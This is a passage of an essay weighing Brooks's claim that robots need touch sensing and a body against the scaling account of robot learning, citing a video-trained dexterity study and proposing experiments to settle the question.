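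This is a strong argument about what robots need to sense, but it isn't an argument against scaling. If somebody built good touch sensors and collected a million hours of data from them, Brooks's objection would largely disappear. Video may also be more useful than he allows. *EgoScale* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports training a model on over 20,000 hours of first-person video with labelled hand movements. The error fell steadily as more video was added, and the training raised the success rate of a robot with a many-jointed hand by 54% compared with a model trained without the video. The test did not establish whether such a robot would eventually match a person who can feel what she is doing.

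Engineers could settle much of this by training two robots, identical except that only one has touch sensors, on more and more hours of the same tasks. If the camera-only robot stopped improving at tasks like lighting a match or doing up buttons while the other continued to improve, that would be strong evidence against the companies' reliance on video. If the camera-only robot caught up after ten or a hundred times as much training, Brooks would be wrong about dexterity, though perhaps right about the most efficient way to achieve it.

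The claim that a body is necessary needs a different test. Researchers could build mechanical contraptions that nobody has described before and compare how well two groups of models predict what each one will do. One group would be trained only on text and images, while the other, with models of the same size, would also have controlled robots. If the models without robot experience caught up as compute increased, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence about the physical world requires a body. If they levelled off well below the others however much compute they used, proponents of the scaling account would have to accept that compute can't replace bodily experience.
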